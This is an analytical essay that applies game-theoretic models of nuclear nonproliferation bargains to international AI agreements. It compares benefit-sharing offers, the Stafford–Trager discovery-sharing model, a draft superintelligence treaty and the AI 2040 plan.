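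Smith and Spaniel (2021), in *Do nonproliferation agreements constrain?*, also tested whether agreements work by reducing a state's technical ability. They estimated how capable Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have become without their deals with the United States, and Argentina and Brazil without their agreement with each other. They found that the agreements had made very little difference to the countries' capability. This result fits Spaniel's model, in which a state that keeps its skills also keeps its bargaining power, but it fits equally well with the sceptics' view that these countries would have held back anyway.

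Fuhrmann's finding suggests a weakness in offering technology in exchange for restraint. If civilian help reduced the cost of building from 45 to 18, the yearly offer needed to prevent building would rise from 45 to 48. Oil or money would have this effect only if the recipient used it for the programme.

A state may also gain by waiting. Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a weapons programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme. The Carnegie Endowment argues instead that a state's bargaining position is strongest when it can first produce material for a bomb, because each further step makes its promise to stop harder to believe. North Korea in 1994 is compatible with both accounts, because it could already make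 plutonium and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

### A bargain between the superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) treats the NPT as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas most descriptions present it as an exchange between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Each superpower wanted to keep the bomb from the other's allies and could offer to restrain its own allies in return. Moscow, for example, was determined to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany, and Washington dropped plans for a shared NATO nuclear force while the two were negotiating the treaty.

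In one model, according to a summary by the Stanton Foundation, states join the Non-Proliferation Treaty either willingly or because the superpowers press them. If so, Article IV's promise of help with civilian nuclear power explains only part of the treaty's success. In the 1970s, for instance, the United States stopped South Korea's weapons programme largely by threatening to withdraw its protection, which was worth far more to Seoul than help with reactors.

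The timing gives the theory some support. In a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Leopoldo Nuti describes a marked shift in American policy towards non-proliferation and attributes it to the Soviet Union's gradual achievement of strategic parity. Once neither superpower could hope for superiority over the other, both had more reason to protect their joint lead over everyone else. The same review notes an exception in Pakistan, where the United States set non-proliferation aside for other goals. The Quincy Institute reports that superpower cooperation has faltered more recently, and that Russia and China now act as spoilers. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this threatens the NPT more than a shortage of civilian assistance would.

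Collusion of this kind is very different from mutual renunciation. Under the treaty, the superpowers kept their weapons, and with them the largest positional gains, while asking other states to give up smaller ones. The United States and China could make a similar bargain over AI by agreeing to keep frontier systems from everyone else, but they would still be racing each other, and most of the shared risk would remain.

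### How AI differs

Frontier AI would be much harder to buy out than a bomb because it has far more civilian value. In Spaniel's model a weapon brings only leverage, and both sides gain when nobody pays to build it. Suppose that building frontier AI would bring the state in the example another 30 a year in growth and medicines. It would then want 75 of the disputed 100 in return for not building. That would leave its rival with 25, so the rival would rather let it build and keep 50. Without frontier AI, the two together would save the 5 a year it costs to build but lose the 30 in benefits, so a deal would make sense only if it also removed a danger worth more than 25 a year to them. Finke compares AI to nuclear and biological weapons because it is dangerous, but compares restrictions on it to environmental treaties because they would mean giving up economic benefits.

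Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. The uranium in most power reactor fuel is less than 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a typical bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same enrichment plant can produce both, but an inspector can take a sample and measure the difference. An inspector can't sort AI models this way into those that repair software flaws and those that exploit them, because a single model can do both. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to check, but it would hold back medical research along with weapons.

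This makes Fuhrmann's problem worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes rewarding states that accept safeguards with access to advanced chips, but a state would also need those chips to break the agreement. Suppliers would at least have more control over the chips than they have over nuclear technology. According to the same proposal, many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

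Inspecting AI could also pose a greater security risk than inspecting missiles. Vaynman points out that intrusive monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses to its adversary, which is one reason governments often prefer no agreement. Counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to make them, but examining a training run closely enough to learn its purpose might teach an inspector how to repeat it.

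States would also differ widely in how quickly they could start again. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A country with chips, engineers and electricity could therefore credibly threaten to resume, and in Spaniel's model that threat would keep the payments coming. Most countries have never had enough chips to make such a threat, so any compensation they received for abstaining would depend on the goodwill of the states that paid it, or on some other leverage over those states.

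## What AI benefit-sharing proposals can and cannot replace

A state that gives up frontier AI could receive money, medicines, access to another country's models or a promise of protection in return. These offers make up for different losses. A share of AI profits can pay for hospitals, but it does little for a government that fears a rival's army.

Benefit-sharing means giving other states money, access, resources or results that come from AI. If the gift changes the relative power of giver and receiver, it is also power-sharing. Even money can do this, because a state can buy weapons with a large enough sum. The distinction still matters in a negotiation because leading states are much more willing to share benefits than power.

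### What a leading state could offer

GovAI's full report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), groups the options by stage of production. A leading state can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. It can share access to finished systems, or it can share the profits.

Money is the most flexible offer, because the recipient can spend it on roads or schools as easily as on AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Under another, a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay the dividends to people abroad, so payments would tend to rise with the disruption AI caused. The record of foreign aid is a reason to doubt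 such promises, since only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

Access to hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers, costs less to provide. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country, so a lower price there could make a real difference to people who are online.

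Computing power lets a country adapt models to its own languages and diseases, if it also has engineers and data. A supplier can reduce or withdraw cloud computing at any time, but it can't easily recover chips it has already delivered. Sharing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, gives the recipient even more independence, because it can then run and modify the model without anyone's permission.

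A state could also receive finished results, a vote in a joint body or a security guarantee.

| Offer | What it replaces | What it leaves or adds | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or a share of profits | Lost income and tax revenue | Leaves the fear of a rival's lead | It can stop future payments |
| Access to hosted models | Productivity and better public services | Adds dependence | At once |
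| Finished results, such as drugs | Health gains | Leaves all positional losses | Not once the recipient can make them |
| Computing power | The ability to develop local applications | Shifts power if the supply is large | Cloud access at once, delivered chips hardly at all |
| Model weights | Use of AI without a supplier's permission | Shifts power and makes misuse easier | No |
| A vote in a joint body | Some influence and standing | Leaves lost growth and medicines | Only by changing the rules |
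| Security guarantees | Part of the protection a lead would give | Leaves lost growth and medicines | Yes, even in a crisis |

### Why the safest offers do least for a state's position

The benefits a leading state can safely share mainly replace the absolute gains a recipient would get from having its own frontier AI. The leading state loses almost nothing, for example, when patients abroad take a drug that its AI discovered. Sharing model weights and chips would do more to improve the recipient's position relative to its rivals, but the recipient could use them to attack networks or to train a competing model.

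A supplier can reduce the danger by sharing a model that is older, specialised or slow, and by monitoring how people use it. These precautions also make the offer less valuable to a state that cares about its position relative to rivals. A hospital can do a great deal with last year's model, but that model would be less useful to an air force whose opponent has this year's.

Access that the supplier can revoke also deepens dependence. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before the promise. The EU's cybersecurity agency's loss of access to Mythos in June 2026 was a mild example.

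Permanent gifts have the opposite problem, because a state that already has the weights, or all of the money, can restart its own programme. The giver therefore wants to be able to stop giving, and the recipient wants to be sure that it won't. Instalments are the obvious compromise, and a third party could hold the money until both sides had complied.

Some benefit-sharing offers only remove a penalty. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Suppose a country would have bought chips worth 20 to it. If a leading state blocks the sale and later allows it as a reward for signing a treaty, the country gets only what it would have had anyway, and it has given up its own AI development.

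### Paying for a rival's lead

One reply to this dilemma is that money can compensate a state for giving up a lead if the state wanted the lead for the benefits it would bring. In the earlier game between two equal states with no shared risk, each gets 50 if both build frontier AI. If one stays out, it gets −20 and the builder gets 100. Sharing the whole absolute gain would raise the abstaining state's payoff to 10, and another 40 in money would bring it to 50, the same as in a race. The builder would still have 60.

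Any payment between 40 and 50 would therefore leave neither state worse off than a race. That range is only 10 wide, which is the cost of the second project that nobody now has to build. If the recipient spent its 40 on missiles, the builder's lead would shrink and the builder would be willing to pay less. As in Spaniel's model of nuclear bargains, the method works only for things that states can divide, so it cannot compensate a government that wants to be first for its own sake.

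A guarantee can reduce the payment the abstaining state needs. If it halved the state's expected loss from its rival's lead, from 50 to 25, the payment would fall from 40 to 15. A builder that never meant to exploit its lead gives up little by making such a promise, while one that did gives up a lot. The abstaining state can't easily tell which kind of builder it faces, and Ukraine's experience shows that an assurance may fail in a crisis.

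Defensive technology is easier to rely on because it doesn't depend on the giver's goodwill once the recipient operates it. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that defends networks or detects disease outbreaks, which would protect the giver too. They cite the United States, which shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

Roles in international AI governance could make up for some lost standing. There is plenty of room to offer them. In a UN count that Dennis and colleagues report, the G7 countries had joined all seven of a sample of recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries had joined none. A leading state gives up little by inviting other countries to speak. Giving them a vote on what it may train or deploy would be a real concession, and therefore worth more to them. But standing is partly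 relative. A permanent seat on a small council impresses people because most countries don't have one, so such seats can satisfy only a few governments.

All these promises become weaker if the builder might gain a decisive advantage, because it could then stop paying, ignore the guarantee and overrule the council, and nobody could punish it.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of a race

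*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that is meant to solve this problem by keeping the recipient strong enough to race. Two states, a leader and a laggard, are pursuing what the paper calls transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows how many smaller discoveries it will take. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states.

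Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means racing.

In one worked example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to the leader while only the leader has it, and 0.45 to each state once both have it. If the leader shares an old discovery when it makes a new one, it gains 0.9 and loses 0.45, while the laggard gains 0.45, so each state is 0.45 better off. The laggard also saves the 1 per period it would have put into research, and each state's expected loss from accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In exchange, the laggard gives up its chance of winning, which would be worth 1 per period, and accepts that it will lose 4 per period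 when the leader wins.

Whether both sides accept the deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. If it is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is two behind, both prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because it expects to win. So a government might get a better offer by narrowing the gap first, which is an unfortunate incentive in an agreement meant to prevent a race.

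Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. If the loser lost only 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because it would have less to fear from a race. If the near-term benefits are small enough, a laggard that is far behind gives up without a deal. If they are too large, the states don't agree at any gap, because both want the discoveries for themselves. Agreement at only certain gaps requires benefits between these extremes, and frequent discoveries that are each unlikely to bring the breakthrough.

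Stafford and Trager also considered cash payments. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race but shares no discoveries, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before the payments end. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal can unravel from the beginning. Spaniel found the same weakness in deals with a state that is about to lose its ability to build nuclear weapons. Cash can still work when discoveries come slowly, and in some cases it works where sharing discoveries does not.

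Neither kind of sharing needs perfect inspection. Stafford and Trager find that a laggard that could do research in secret may still choose not to if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do great damage. If the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a schedule. But a run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard couldn't tell this from cheating.

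The historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries without them objected to being permanently excluded. The superpowers then added the clauses on peaceful nuclear technology. As in the model, the states that were ahead kept the weapon.

The bargain therefore compensates the laggard for little more than giving up its chance of winning. It replaces ordinary technical progress, but the laggard still faces the consequences of the leader's victory. A government that expected that victory to end its independence might prefer to race even from far behind.

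Benefit-sharing also differs from mutual renunciation, because a leader that stopped research would have no new discoveries to share. It could share its existing ones, but in the model that only moves 0.45 a period from the leader to the laggard. The assumption that the leader loses what the laggard gains suits commercial secrets better than medicine. A treatment cures as many patients in one country whether or not another country has it, so a leader would lose much less by sharing medical discoveries than the model implies.

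### A treaty that keeps existing AI in use

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop the leader as well. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs would need approval only if they exceeded 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do 10²² calculations in roughly a week but would need about two years at full speed to do 10²⁴.

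Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but developers could give those models only limited further training. The draft would also let supervised work in areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars exceed the limit. It would therefore preserve part of the absolute gain, though how much depends on whether specialised systems can find the treatments that people hope for from general ones.

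The draft deals with positional losses mainly by stopping both leaders. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, and it offers no payment for that. It argues that a race could kill everyone, so the United States would be compensated by a lower shared risk. That would probably be enough for a president who believed the chance of extinction was 10 per cent, but one who put it at 0.1 per cent might want more.

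The draft proposes to attract other countries with different incentives, namely security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It suggests economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips, so part of what members would receive is access they could previously have bought.

The two leaders would also gain control over other countries' training runs. Only the United States and China would initially sit on the executive council, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. They could invite other members to join the council's discussions and might later give some of them seats. Any training run above 10²² calculations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either government could therefore refuse to let a Brazilian laboratory train a medium-sized model for its own hospitals,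 although the technical body could make approval the default for medical work.

This might still be better for Brazil than a world in which one country owned superintelligence. But Brazil would depend on two inspectors instead of suppliers. Giving the other members a vote on what counts as permitted AI would replace more of what they lose than another subsidy would.

### A plan that publishes the research

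The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends letting AI development continue slowly and in public. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to a reader's summary, *Executive summary*, the world first pauses all new training. When training resumes, leading companies must publish their algorithms and give access to their models, and dozens of companies around the world catch up.

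Publishing AI research shares power on a scale that few other proposals would. Nobody can take back published research, so a country that uses it doesn't have to trust the country that produced it. The leading country loses most of its advantage in ideas, while all countries keep working towards the absolute gains.

Publication also helps anyone who wants to build a dangerous system in secret, so the plan depends on monitoring the hardware. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. Countries would also keep the ability to destroy one another's AI computing power if the agreement failed.

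Advantages in hardware would remain, though the plan would limit them with caps. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes a rule under which production of robots and computing power could at most quadruple each year. In 2032 the United States could have 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100 chips. A permit for one robot would cost about $200,000, so the American robot permits alone would be worth about $16 trillion.

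A share of those permits could generously compensate a country with few robots. But a country that can build millions of robots can probably also build many weapons, so dividing the permits also divides power. The reviewer expects this division to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, which seems right.

The plan's growth estimates are far above the highest of the earlier estimates, 18 per cent a year. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that the plan projects growth of 50 per cent in 2032. A reader's comment under AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that puts world GDP roughly 200 times higher by the end of the 2030s, which implies average growth of about 70 per cent a year. At 10 per cent a year, the world economy would be 2.6 times as large after a decade. Critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how much automated research would achieve and how quickly the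 results would spread.

In the same footnote's forecast, the average person's wealth also rises about 200-fold, partly because of a payment called the Citizen's Dividend. But the summary describes the dividend as an American response to unemployment, and a country without robots, chips or a claim on another country's dividend could fall far behind even as the world average rose.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different criticism, that the plan would mostly give the United States and China better information with which to threaten each other. Agreements between equals usually narrow what the parties can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. In a reply, a defender of the plan says that open research and the ability to destroy computing power would still be a considerable improvement. The defender also accepts that the side falling behind has more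 reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would have less reason to sign and the United States would have more.

*AI 2040* leaves much less to compensate for than the draft treaty does, because growth and research continue. But every country also moves closer to superintelligence, and the plan succeeds only if the extra decade is long enough to make superintelligence safe.

### Where the benefits come from if nobody builds

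If the parties to a treaty all stop building frontier AI, they cannot share profits from systems they never build. The Windfall Clause might never pay anything, and shares in AI companies would probably fall on the day the treaty was signed. The parties could still share existing AI, the specialised systems the treaty permits, and money from the rest of their economies.

Many existing AI models are already on sale or free to download, so a promise of access adds little for a country that already has access. People who can't use these models yet have more to gain. In 2023 only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. Cables, electricity and cheap phones would let more of them benefit from models that would stay available under any treaty, and would be useful for other reasons too. Chips that companies had bought for training could also run existing models, which should make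 those models cheaper to use.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* gives an idea of what these substitutes would have to match. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can replace them completely. Annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second world, and the median difference is 2.6 points. If the median gap lasted 20 years, the second economy would end up about two-thirds larger than the first.

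RAND treats its results as an upper bound because they assume that advanced AI is safe and successfully deployed. The loss could also be smaller if a treaty allowed more than assistive AI. Even so, a country would need a great deal of safety or stability in return for giving up that much growth, and better internet access for people who lack it would not make up for the loss to the United States or China.

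Two equal states also cannot fill the gap by paying each other. If one state pays the other 20, the benefit from joint abstention rises by 20 for one and falls by 20 for the other, so the treaty becomes no easier for both to sign or keep. To raise the benefit for both, they need something new, such as joint medical research or freer trade, and they have to make it conditional on the treaty, because cooperation they would have pursued anyway gives neither a reason to comply.

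Payments are more useful between unequal states. A state that is behind can compensate the leader for giving up a better chance of winning, and a rich country can help a poorer one that loses access to future models. States could also agree in advance on how to divide the proceeds if development resumes. Such an agreement would require no payment now and could make each state worry less about who restarts first, although a country that restarted in secret might not honour it.

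Promises to share AI's benefits are easier to believe if all parties give up seeking a decisive advantage, because each still has some way to punish another that stops sharing. The benefits would be smaller, but a state would be more likely to receive them.

### Countries with little chance of leading

If every state stopped, most governments would lose only a small chance of leading. Suppose a lead means a gain of 50 for the state that gets it and a loss of 50 for every other state. A state with a 1 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 0.5 from that chance and lose 49.5 from the chance that another state wins, a net loss of 49. If everyone stops, it avoids that loss, whereas the leader in the earlier example would give up an expected gain of 30.

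The improvement would be smaller for countries under an ally's nuclear protection. But the positional case for a general halt is stronger for nearly all of these states than for the United States.

What these countries need in return for staying out depends on whether the leaders also stop building frontier AI. If the leaders continue, a country that stays out can still buy or receive medicines and software, so its greatest unmet need is protection from the leaders' power. Votes, guarantees and technology it can run without permission would help most, though discounted access to future models would also be attractive. If the leaders stop, that danger is smaller, but the country can no longer buy the frontier systems it was waiting for, and an offer of discounted access to them would be worthless. Money, internet access and the results of permitted research then become more useful.

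Their bargaining power also varies. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which dominates the supply of machines that print advanced chips, and the United States has needed Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean cooperation for its export controls. These governments could ask for a real vote. Rodriguez and Cox describe an *AI 2040* agreement that would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

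A country with neither has less to trade, but someone could build a data centre on its territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States and China halted development without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. The two leaders would therefore have a reason to offer such countries something in return for signing, even though their signatures matter little today.
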